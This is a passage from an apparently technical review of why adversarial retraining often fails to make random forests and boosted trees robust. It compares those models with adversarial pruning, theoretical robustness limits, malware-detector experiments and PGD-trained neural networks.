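If the retraining loop of Li and colleagues runs until the attack finds nothing new, $D-B$ should be close to 0 for that attack. Their guarantee doesn't limit $E-D$.

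### Shallower trees

If box memorisation explains the failures, trees too shallow to build small boxes should be less fragile. The best-known experiment on depth is in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, where shallow boosted trees stayed fragile.

This result is weaker evidence against the overfitting explanation than it looks. The shallow trees had ordinary training, with no added adversarial examples to memorise. The experiment shows that limiting depth doesn't make an ensemble robust, but not whether it would make adversarial retraining more effective.

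A theorem in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* makes the same point about rule lists, which are very simple models made of a chain of if-then rules, equivalent to a one-sided tree. Suppose the first rule labels a web address "legitimate" whenever a single yes-or-no feature is "yes". An attacker can then get any phishing address past the list by switching that feature on. The list is far too short to memorise the training data, so a model can be fragile without overfitting.

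Andriushchenko and Hein come closer to a direct test because they varied the depth of adversarially trained ensembles. They used adversarial boosting, generating attacks with a random search under L-infinity and training on equal numbers of original and adversarial examples. The table gives the exact robust test error in percent and includes depth-4 trees from ordinary boosting for comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary, depth 4 | Adversarial, depth 1 | Adversarial, depth 2 | Adversarial, depth 4 | Adversarial, depth 8 |
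|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 81.0 | 15.3 | 29.2 | 27.0 | 19.7 |
| Diabetes | 55.2 | 33.1 | 38.3 | 46.8 | 77.9 |
| RNA sequences | 41.6 | 26.1 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 30.8 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 90.7 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 99.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
| Signs: 100 limit and roadworks | 6.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
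| Signs: 30 and 70 limits | 31.4 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 26.7 | 25.5 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal on most of these datasets, which limits how general the overfitting explanation can be. Depth had no consistent effect, since increasing it from 2 to 8 raised the error on four datasets and lowered it on the other four.

The diabetes row looks most like box memorisation, since the dataset has only 614 training points and the error more than doubled between depth 1 and depth 8. But ordinary boosting showed the same trend, with errors of 44.8%, 55.2% and 83.1% at depths 2, 4 and 8. Deep trees were therefore fragile on these data with or without added examples.

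The depth-1 column also shows that adversarial training can fall short for reasons other than boxes. A tree of depth 1, called a stump, puts one threshold on one feature, so it can't enclose anything in a box. Any change it makes for one example also applies to every input on the same side of the threshold. Even so, adversarially trained stumps did worse on all eight datasets than stumps whose training minimised the worst-case loss exactly. The gap was 1.0 to 13.3 points, and was largest on the digits 2 and 6.

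The adversarially trained stumps reached useful robustness only with a small shrinkage parameter (0.1), which multiplies each new tree's output. Shrinkage is a standard way to stop boosting from fitting its training data too closely, so this detail points towards overfitting of a more general kind.

### Early stopping, leaf size and more trees

Andriushchenko and Hein also held back a fifth of the training data and used it to decide how many boosting rounds to keep. With trees of depth 4 and a maximum of 150 rounds, ordinary boosting kept between 18 and 150. Adversarial training kept 3 rounds on breast cancer, 1 on diabetes, 2 on the RNA data, 5 and 6 on the two digit tasks, 12 on the shoes, and 40 and 26 on the two road sign tasks.

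With adversarial training, boosting rounds beyond the first few did not improve results on the held-back data enough to be worth keeping. This is probably the best published hint that adversarially trained trees overfit, since we would expect the same result if the later trees were fitting peculiarities of the adversarial examples. The same paper's robust method kept between 9 and 148 rounds on the same data, so boosting against an attacker is not in itself the cause.

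Another possible explanation is that the tree fitted in each round of adversarial training corrects weaknesses in the current ensemble but introduces others. Results could then get worse on both training and held-out inputs, which would not be overfitting to the inputs. Recording $D$ after every round would distinguish the two explanations. Andriushchenko and Hein suggest that adversarial training may not suit classifiers built in stages.

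The trained models' thresholds show some of what adversarial training left unfixed. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are fully black (0) or fully white (1), and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust ensemble for the digits 2 and 6 put nearly all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where the attacker could not push a fully black or white pixel across them. The adversarially trained ensemble had moved many of its thresholds towards that range but still had quite a few near 0 and 1. This partial correction fits neither pure memorisation nor a clean general fix.

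Leaf size may matter more than depth, since requiring a minimum number of training examples per leaf directly prevents a leaf from enclosing only one. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees for all ten digits went to depth 30 with at least 100 training examples in each leaf, and greater depth made them more robust. Deep trees can therefore be robust if their leaves are large and their training takes the attacker into account. But these trees differed from adversarially trained ones in both respects, so we can't tell how much the leaf size contributed.

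The number of trees has mixed effects as well. For ordinary boosting, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* reports the average L-infinity change an attack needed to succeed as the ensemble grew. On handwritten digits it rose from 0.033 with 20 trees to 0.072 with 200. On forest cover types it fell from 0.066 to 0.055, and on the RNA data from 0.057 to 0.052. These models had no adversarial examples to memorise either, so the figures are better evidence about boosting than about retraining.

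### The same recipe on four datasets

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) used one retraining recipe on four datasets and got very different results. If forests failed mainly because of how trees store examples, the results should have been broadly similar.

The attack was a genetic search that changed several features at once and respected each dataset's rules, such as fixed relations between features. The study retrained each forest on examples made by this attack, then ran the attack on test inputs with a budget four times as large as in training. The table shows the attack's success rates in percent.

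| Defence | Loans | Botnet traffic | Malware | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.51 | 5.41 | 39.30 | 31.89 |
| Retraining | 3.90 | 4.67 | 37.69 | 22.14 |
| Extra features | 19.73 | 6.63 | 28.52 | 20.99 |
| Both | 0.77 | 4.67 | 28.98 | 15.94 |

The loan forest can't have memorised only a small neighbourhood of each added example, because adversarial training cut an attack's success rate on new inputs by nine tenths, even though the attack had a larger budget than the one used in training. The same procedure had almost no effect on malware.

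The extra features suggest one reason for the difference. Each is computed from two existing features and is "yes" when exactly one of them is above its average, and "no" otherwise. An attacker who changes an original feature may have to change the extra one too, to keep them consistent. On malware, these features cut the attack's success rate by about 11 points, while retraining cut it by less than 2. Some of the weakness may therefore lie in the features rather than in how the forest fits them. However, these consistency requirements also make valid adversarial examples harder to find, so part of the improvement could come from the search failing more often rather than from a sounder forest.

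*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) distinguishes a "learning" vulnerability, which retraining can reduce, from a "feature vulnerability", which it can't. If an attacker can give a malicious file nearly the same feature values as a harmless one, no classifier that uses only those features can separate them. The study retrained a random forest and a support vector machine on 1,000 altered samples with 50, 100 or 150 changes each. Attacks on the retrained classifier pushed the malicious samples closer to the harmless ones, a sign that the classes were starting to overlap.

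Weak features would tend to raise $B$, because the model would misclassify many of its own added examples. If it could classify them correctly only by separating nearly identical points, $B$ would stay low and $D$ would rise. A study that reports only $E$ can't distinguish weak features from memorisation.

One of Rajhans and Khawarev's XGBoost models also made small gains against attacks it hadn't trained on. Pure box memorisation doesn't easily explain this, because a model that had only memorised the output of one attack wouldn't be expected to improve against others.

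### Why robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) gives a theoretical basis for overfitting to the inputs, the gap $E-D$. It shows that a model can learn a task in the ordinary sense from very little data but need much more to withstand an attacker.

Their main example has two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, and inputs with $d$ features:

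$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z .$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed pattern whose entries have a typical size of 1, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. A simple learner estimates the pattern by averaging $y_i x_i$ over its training examples. This gives a weight vector $w$, and the learner classifies a new input by the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$, the sum of the products of weights and features. An attacker who can change every feature by $\epsilon$ lowers the score for the correct class to

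$$y\langle w,x\rangle - \epsilon\sum_j |w_j| .$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 10,000 features, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, the noise level is 3 and the attacker's budget is 0.5. After a single training example, the average score for the correct class is 10,000, with a spread of about 1,000, so the learner almost never misclassifies an unperturbed input. But noise dominates the individual weights, which have an average size of about 2.5. The attacker can subtract $0.5 \times 10{,}000 \times 2.5$, or about 12,600, from the score, which is enough to make the learner misclassify almost every input.

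With 25 training examples, the noise in each weight falls to a fifth and the average size of the weights drops to about 1.02. The attacker can then subtract only about 5,100 from a score of 10,000, so nearly every input stays correct. Ordinary accuracy was near perfect from the start because independent errors in the weights cancel out over many features, whereas an attacker makes them all count in the same direction.

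Schmidt and colleagues proved that this problem affects every learning algorithm, not just the simple one. When the noise level is a suitable constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for high ordinary accuracy, but doing well under attack takes at least $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, up to a constant factor. The number of examples needed to withstand attack therefore grows with the number of features.

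The theorem applies to every algorithm, including trees, but only for data of this kind. In a second example, each feature is either −1 or +1. An attacker who can move a feature by less than 1 can't change its sign, so a model that first rounds every feature to −1 or +1 undoes the attack and needs no more data than an ordinary learner. A tree test with its threshold at 0 does the same rounding. Trees therefore have a natural advantage on such features, and the need for more data is not a general reason for them to fail.

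More data may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues point out that many non-parametric methods approach the most accurate possible classifier as the data grow, but that this classifier need not be robust. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) proved that when the classes are well separated and data are unlimited, suitable nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers become both accurate and robust, but histogram classifiers need not. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes and gives each box the majority label of the points inside it.

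That result is the closest theoretical counterpart to the box argument. An attacker can move an input into a gap where ordinary data never fall, so no amount of ordinary data determines the label there. A nearest-neighbour rule extends the label of the closest point into the gap, while a box edge may cut across it anywhere. But forests differ from histograms because trees choose their thresholds using the labels and forests average many partitions. Retraining also deliberately puts points into the gaps. The theorem makes it plausible that boxes are a poor shape for robustness, but it doesn't cover retrained ensembles.

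### Predictions without measurements

Retraining studies usually report something close to $E$, but not $B$ or $D$. The central prediction of the overfitting explanation is that a fragile retrained forest has a low $B$ and a much higher $D$, and no one seems to have tested this. No one seems to have measured the size of the corrected region around an added example either. For a small forest, an exact attack starting from that example could measure it.

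Modest experiments could test several other predictions. If small boxes are the cause, requiring 10 or 100 training points per leaf should raise $B$ and lower $D$. Training on ten different adversarial examples per input instead of one should reduce $D-B$, while collecting ten times as many original inputs should mainly reduce $E-D$. Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of both inputs and adversarial examples in their malware test and saw no change, but their added examples came from attacks that didn't resemble the one they were defending against, so the result doesn't test either prediction.

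The depth experiment also needs repeating on retrained random forests, because the existing results come from boosting, where each tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Random forests grow each tree independently and to full size, which makes box memorisation most likely.

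## When the two classes overlap

Better training can't remove every error under attack. Some points with opposite labels lie so close together that no classifier can protect both, and some attackers can copy the features of a harmless input exactly. Both limits also apply to neural networks and support vector machines, so retraining can fail for reasons that aren't specific to trees.

### Points that are too close

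Suppose a training set has three points on one feature: 0.40 with class A, 0.46 with class B and 0.52 with class A. The attacker's budget is 0.05. To classify the first two points robustly, a model must predict A everywhere from 0.35 to 0.45 and B everywhere from 0.41 to 0.51. It can't do both, because the ranges overlap between 0.41 and 0.45. Two points with opposite labels conflict in this way whenever they are less than twice the budget apart, so the point at 0.46 also conflicts with the one at 0.52.

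Ordinary training doesn't account for how close points of different classes are to each other. Suppose three points lie at 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52 on one feature, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. A fully grown tree puts thresholds at 0.43 and 0.49 and classifies all three correctly, but each point is only 0.03 from a threshold, so an attacker who can move points slightly farther than that can flip all three predictions. With more features, a forest that fits such points has a decision boundary that winds between them.

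Adversarial retraining mixes the two classes more closely. Suppose full-budget attacks move the A points to 0.45 and 0.47 and the B point to 0.41, and we add all three with their correct labels. A fully grown tree can still fit the six points, with thresholds at 0.405, 0.43, 0.455 and 0.465. The original point at 0.52 is now safe, but the other two original points are 0.005 from a threshold instead of 0.03.

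### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues propose deleting data instead of adding it. Their method, adversarial pruning, links every pair of training points that conflict. It then finds the smallest set that includes at least one point from each linked pair, known as a minimum vertex cover. It removes that set and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest.

In the example, both links end at 0.46, so removing that one point eliminates them both. The two remaining points belong to class A, and a tree trained on them predicts A everywhere. It misclassifies the removed B point, but the attacker can no longer change any prediction. The robust error on the original three points falls from three in three to one in three.

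No classifier could do better on these points, because every link causes at least one error. Links that share no points each cause a separate error. With two classes, the largest number of such links equals the size of the minimum vertex cover, and standard algorithms find both quickly. With three or more classes, finding the minimum cover is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

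Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, use the same graph to calculate a limit for any model with two classes. If $M$ is a largest set of links with no points in common, then on the $n$ points in the graph

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{|M|}{n}.$$

The limit varies greatly between datasets. With features scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 leaves the limit unchanged on the cylinder-bands dataset. On blood-transfusion data, the same budget makes it impossible for any model, including a retrained forest, to beat one that always predicts the more common class. Vos and Verwer criticise earlier comparisons of robust trees for choosing budgets arbitrarily, and recommend budgets that still leave a model something to learn.

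On some of the training sets, even the best possible tree of depth 1 or 2 reached the limit, so predicting a constant within each box was not a handicap there.

The limit is optimistic because it counts only conflicts between points in the sample. A small sample with many features may contain few close pairs even if the underlying classes overlap. Yes-or-no features hide conflicts completely under L-infinity because any two different rows are exactly 1 apart.

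### The r-optimal classifier

Pruning has a theoretical counterpart for the whole population of inputs. Let $\rho(f,x)$ be the distance from input $x$ to the nearest input that classifier $f$ puts in a different class. The *astuteness* of $f$ at radius $r$ is

$$\text{ast}(f,r)=\Pr\big[f(x)=y \ \text{ and } \ \rho(f,x)\ge r\big],$$

the share of inputs that it classifies both correctly and robustly. Yang and colleagues define the r-optimal classifier as the one with the highest astuteness. At $r=0$ this is the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible.

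The Bayes optimal classifier can be very different from the most astute one. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a line, and the likelier class alternates between A and B every 0.02. The Bayes optimal classifier switches its prediction at each change, so every input is within 0.02 of a boundary and the classifier's astuteness at a radius of 0.05 is 0. A classifier that always predicts A has an astuteness of about one half.

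To build the r-optimal classifier, we would choose one region for each class, at least $2r$ apart, so that together they hold as much correctly labelled probability as possible. Any input within $r$ of a region gets that region's label. Pruning solves the same problem using the training points instead of the population. Yang and colleagues prove that the r-optimal classifier maximises astuteness, but only conjecture that a forest trained on pruned data will come close to it.

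### Pruned and retrained forests

One study compared pruning with a single round of adversarial retraining on nine datasets. In the table, distance means the average L-infinity change that the study's approximate attack needed to change the forest's prediction, over 100 test inputs that the forest classified correctly. The next two columns give the distance after each defence divided by the ordinary forest's distance, so 1.00 means no change.

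| Dataset | Distance, ordinary forest | Retrained | Pruned | Accuracy, ordinary → pruned (%) | Training points kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.446 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 84.5 → 84.0 | 93 |
| Breast cancer | 0.383 | 0.87 | 1.26 | 97.0 → 96.5 | 98 |
| Forest cover type | 0.214 | 1.02 | 2.13 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 71 |
| Diabetes | 0.184 | 1.19 | 2.22 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 67 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.188 | 1.04 | 1.77 | 79.0 → 75.5 | 61 |
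| Dresses and sandals | 0.246 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 100.0 → 92.5 | 87 |
| Fourclass | 0.133 | 1.03 | 3.59 | 98.0 → 66.5 | 68 |
| Half-moons | 0.149 | 1.04 | 1.82 | 93.0 → 75.5 | 57 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.250 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 97.0 → 94.5 | 86 |

Pruning increased the distance on all nine datasets and beat retraining on eight. But some of the largest gains came with a heavy loss of accuracy, which the distance measure doesn't reflect. The study measures distance only on inputs that the model gets right, and if a model always gives the same answer, no change to those inputs can make it wrong.

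The diabetes result comes close to that extreme. The pruned forest's accuracy is 66.0%, the same as Yang and colleagues report for a more heavily pruned nearest-neighbour model that gives every test input the same label. On the fourclass data, pruning more than tripled the distance, but the forest got a third of unaltered inputs wrong, and robust test error would have included those mistakes.

The breast cancer result is more convincing. Removing ten of the 483 training points increased the distance by 26% and added one error on 200 test inputs. The 77% gain on T-shirts and shirts also looks useful, since it came with only seven more test errors.

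Light pruning had little effect. When the required distance between opposite labels was 0.1 instead of 0.3, the pruned forests' distances were 0.92 to 1.36 times those of ordinary forests, with a median of 1.00. At that setting, pruning removed only three of the 13,007 digit images and one of the 12,000 images of dresses and sandals.

The comparison with retraining is uneven. The study uses a setting of 0.3 for both defences, but for pruning this appears to be the full distance between opposite labels, which corresponds to a budget of only 0.15. The retrained forests could therefore train on changes twice as large as those that pruning allowed for. If the distance were instead twice the setting, a setting of 0.5 would put every opposite pair in conflict and leave only one class, or 6,000 of the 12,000 dress and sandal points. Pruning kept 8,139 of them at that setting.

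On some datasets, overlap may explain why retraining did so little. At a setting of 0.5, which corresponds to a budget of 0.25, pruning left only 6,000 of the 12,000 images of T-shirts and shirts. At that budget, no model could do better on the training images than always giving the same answer. Some of the added examples may therefore have made the forest's task impossible, although the attack searched for the nearest adversarial example and would often have stopped well short of 0.3.

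The breast cancer data don't fit this explanation. Even at a setting of 0.5, 95% of the training points remained, so a robust classifier was possible for nearly all of them. Yet retraining reduced the average distance by 13%.

Box memorisation doesn't explain that result well either. Yang and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of five, which allows at most 32 leaves. The enlarged breast cancer data had up to 966 points, so an average leaf in a full tree would hold about 30 of them, and few of the added examples could have a box of their own. A single round of near misses, or noise from testing only 100 inputs, seems a more likely cause.

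### What the cited evidence tested

When Yang and colleagues write that adversarial training seems not to work for non-parametric methods, a group that includes forests, they cite three papers. All three are about nearest neighbours:

- Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, retrained a classifier that copies the label of the single closest training point. They compared it with a forerunner of adversarial pruning, which did better on two of their three datasets at every attack size. On the third, images of digits, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones.
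- Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for nearest neighbours among the internal representations of a neural network. They discuss adversarial training as a defence for neural networks, and say that it leaves them open to attacks that adapt to it.
- Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, protect an image-recognition network by classifying similar images from a database of up to 50 billion instead of the suspicious image itself.

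Later in their paper, Yang and colleagues also cite *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* for boosted trees. That paper bases its criticism of adversarial training on the boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues hardened for telling handwritten 2s from 6s. None of the four sources reports that retraining a random forest failed.

Their results also differ by type of model. They write that adversarial training usually left classifiers worse than undefended ones, but this was true in 16 of 18 comparisons for nearest-neighbour models and only 6 of 18 for single trees and forests. For forests, it is fairer to say that one round of retraining changed little.

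Retraining can harm a nearest-neighbour classifier because the boundary always runs halfway between points with opposite labels, and each added example sits closer to the other class than the original point did. Ordinary data can cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues prove that where both labels can occur at the same place, the distance needed to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed number of neighbours shrinks to zero as the data grow, because points with opposite labels end up closer together. A fully grown tree fits noisy labels in much the same way, but the theorem doesn't cover trees, and averaging many of them may soften the effect.

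### Guarantees with unlimited data

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later supplied the missing theory for adversarial pruning, though not for forests, in the same paper as the previous section's result on well-separated classes. They call a method r-consistent if its astuteness approaches that of the r-optimal classifier as the training data grow, allowing for a slightly smaller radius. They proved that suitable nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers are r-consistent after adversarial pruning, even when the classes overlap.

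The proof applies to methods that weight each training label by position alone. Ordinary decision trees also use the labels to choose their thresholds, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them or to forests built from them.

The paper also shows how a histogram classifier can fail on well-separated classes. In its example, half of the data are positive and lie between 0 and 0.25, and the other half are negative and lie between 0.5 and 1. The classifier keeps halving any cell that contains many points. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty, and empty cells get the negative label by default. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push any positive point above 0.15 into that cell, so robust accuracy is only 80%.

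Pruning can't help here because no two points conflict. An ordinary decision tree would do better than the histogram because it would put its threshold at about 0.375, halfway across the gap, and resist every attack within the budget. Trees become vulnerable when there are several features and the split score doesn't favor the one with the widest gap.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that the adversarial examples of non-parametric methods are mostly caused by the training algorithms. They consider it implausible that real classes lie very close together. The pruning counts support this view for small budgets. At a budget of 0.05, pruning removed at most 6% of the points in each of the seven datasets with more than two features. At 0.15 it removed up to 39%, so whether overlap matters depends heavily on the budget.

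Requiring the same radius across the whole dataset is also crude. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) point out in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* that a large radius reduces accuracy where the classes are close, while a small one gives less protection than the gap allows where they are far apart. Their alternative keeps the Bayes optimal label wherever data can occur and gives any other input the label of the nearest point where data can occur. This loses no accuracy, and the protected distance varies with the local gap between classes.

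Nearest-neighbour classifiers provably approach this ideal if the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size. Some kernel classifiers provably do too, but some histograms again don't. The ideal avoids pruning's loss of accuracy by giving little protection where the classes touch, so accuracy and robustness still conflict.

### When the attacker can copy harmless files

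Even classes that start far apart can overlap after an attack. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, which the previous section introduced for its distinction between learning and feature vulnerability, also defines the two mathematically. Let $e_0$ be the lowest error that any classifier can reach on ordinary data, and $e_1$ the error of that same classifier once an attacker has changed the data. Let $e_2$ be the lowest error that any classifier can reach on the changed data. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* splits the error added by the attack into two parts:

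$$e_1-e_0=(e_2-e_0)+(e_1-e_2).$$

The first bracket is the feature vulnerability and the second is the learning vulnerability.

Suppose the best ordinary classifier has an error of 2%, which rises to 40% under attack, and the best classifier for the changed data has an error of 25%. The attack adds 38 percentage points to the ordinary classifier's error. Retraining could remove 15 of them, which are the learning vulnerability. The other 23 are the feature vulnerability, and only better features could remove them.

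The formula assumes that the attack stays the same after retraining. A real attacker can respond to the new classifier with different changes, so the remaining error may be higher than the formula's estimate.

The study used 6,635 Flash files, of which 2,209 were malicious. Flash was a format for animations and games on web pages. The detector used 50 features, which counted things like images, scripts and calls to built-in functions, with each count capped at 10. The attacker could add content but not remove any, since removing parts might break the malicious code.

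The researchers randomly split the files five times, each time using half for training. To retrain the random forest and the SVM, they made three altered versions of each of 1,000 malicious training files, with 50, 100 and 150 additions. This put 3,000 attack samples into a training set that originally held about 1,100 malicious files.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 additions were enough to get every malicious file past the original SVMs, while the original forest still caught 40% of them. But the attack on the forest used gradients from a surrogate SVM trained on the same data, and according to the paper, a direct attack might have evaded the forest more often.

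Retraining made little difference to either type of model. To explain why, the study estimated how much the altered malicious files overlapped with the harmless ones. With $p_b$ and $p_m$ as the distributions of harmless and altered malicious files, the overlap coefficient is

$$BC=\int\sqrt{p_b(x)\,p_m(x)}\;dx,$$

which is 0 if the two never overlap and 1 if they are identical. Half of this coefficient is an upper limit on the error of the best possible classifier. At 100 additions, attacks on the original SVM raised that limit by 0.076, while attacks on the retrained SVM raised it by 0.131. At 50 additions the figures were 0.045 and 0.081. To evade the retrained model, the attack had to make malicious files more like harmless ones.

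These numbers are weaker evidence of copying than they may seem. They measure the rise in an upper limit on the unavoidable error, so they don't show how much the error itself rose. The calculation also assumes that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread in every direction, so the calculated overlap depends only on the distance between the two averages relative to that spread. But two groups can have similar averages without any malicious file matching a harmless one.

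Adding the 3,000 attack samples barely affected the detectors' performance on ordinary files, which also counts against complete copying. The researchers take this to mean that the samples still differed considerably from harmless files. Perhaps the first attacks mostly exploited gaps in the training data, and only the attacks on the retrained model moved closer to real harmless files. The increase in the overlap measure is consistent with this.

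Retraining did help with new malware that nobody had tailored to evade the detector. The researchers trained on malware from before 2016 and tested on 787 malicious files from 2016. After retraining, the forest's detection rate rose from 65.7% to 75.0%, and the SVM's from 69.5% to 85.1%. But all the harmless files were in the training data, so the test couldn't measure false alarms on new files. Some of the gain may come from the models labeling more files of any kind as malicious after so many malicious examples were added.

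The SVM has a smooth boundary and no leaves or boxes, yet retraining helped it as little as it helped the forest. So the way trees store examples can't be the whole reason retraining failed on these files. The experiment still can't rule out a weakness specific to the forest, because nobody attacked the forest directly.

The conflict graph could give a firmer answer. Only the malicious files change here, so a malicious file conflicts with a harmless one when an attacker can give it the same feature values. The attacker can only add content, so each of the harmless file's counts must be at least as high as the malicious file's, and the differences must total no more than 100. The number of pairs in the largest set of conflicting pairs with no files in common would be the fewest errors that any detector using these features could make.

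## Neural networks given the same training

Overlapping classes limit neural networks as much as they limit trees, yet adversarial training usually makes networks much harder to fool. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD) training. Most of the evidence on it comes from CIFAR-10, where the attacker can usually change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps (L-infinity norm).

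### One training step

A network computes its output from a large number of adjustable weights. PGD training adjusts them as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images, for example 128 of them.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, and move each value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
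4. Pull any value that has gone beyond the budget back to its limit. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, using their correct labels.
6. Discard the changed images and take the next batch.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pull back to the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Suppose a colour value of 100 starts at 103, and the loss rises as the value falls. The attack moves it to 101, 99, 97, 95 and 93. The next step would take it to 91, so the projection puts it at 92, where it stays.

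They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images to check whether it finds bad enough changes. The final points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. A much worse change could still exist, though another gradient attack would probably not find it.

Step 5 relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth loss, adjusting the weights to lower the loss at the worst point also lowers the worst-case loss. Networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, but in practice the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

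The finished CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained digit network fell to 6.4% under the single-step FGSM attack.

### What changes in the model

Neural networks and trees have been trained on similar numbers of adversarial examples, so the number doesn't explain why they differ in robustness. A typical run for a neural network makes 200 passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which produces 10 million adversarial images. Kantchelian and colleagues used more than 11 million adversarial examples to harden their boosted trees.

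But adversarial training always generates examples against the network's current weights, and each update can change all of those weights, whereas adversarial boosting leaves its earlier trees unchanged.

A weight update also affects inputs outside the batch. For example, if a model has the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and a training example at (1, 2) scores too low, adding 0.1 times the example to the weights raises its score by 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. The same update raises the score of a neighbour at (1.1, 1.9) by 0.1 × (1.1 + 3.8) = 0.49. In a tree, correcting the example's leaf does not change the neighbour's score if a leaf boundary separates them.

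In a deep network, the amounts by which the two scores change can differ more, but because the output is continuous, the scores of very close neighbours still change by almost the same amount. How far from an input this protection extends depends on the network and on the attack it trains against.

### Overfitting to the attack

When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces a very limited set of changes, which a network can learn without becoming robust to others. With a small budget, the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

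This failure is now called catastrophic overfitting. Of the three error rates introduced earlier, $B$ is low and $D$ is high, as in a tree that has learned only a near miss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also traces it to the restricted directions of a single-step attack. In its experiments, an L2 penalty did not stop networks from losing their robustness late in training, and limiting the size of the weights helped only partly.

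### Robust overfitting

PGD training avoids that problem but can overfit. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) kept training networks long after they had reached their best held-out result. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then rose to 51.4%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

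They named this robust overfitting. The table shows test error in percent at the point of lowest robust error and at the end of training. (The paper gives training error only as curves.)

| Dataset and budget | Robust error, best → end | Ordinary error at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers, L-infinity 8/255 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
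| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 28.4 → 31.1 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 |

In the first four rows, ordinary error fell slightly while robust error rose, so anyone watching only ordinary accuracy would have kept training. The ImageNet result is less clear-cut because Rice and colleagues continued training an existing model, its results fluctuated a lot, and its ordinary error rose too.

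In robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the attack is the same in training and testing. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images. Robust overfitting widens the gap $E-D$, and it also appeared in networks whose FGSM training had not failed catastrophically.

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they would have got by choosing the version with the test set.

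Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a later method that balances ordinary and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Plain PGD training did as well when Rice and colleagues used its best checkpoint from training. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

Other common remedies for overfitting did worse without early stopping. The smaller network's error ended at 53.0% with an L1 penalty on its weights, 48.8% when training masked a patch of each image, and 49.1% when it blended pairs of images. Adding 500,000 outside images, labelled by another classifier, brought the best error down to 40.2%, but the error fluctuated so much that it averaged 47.1% over the last few passes.

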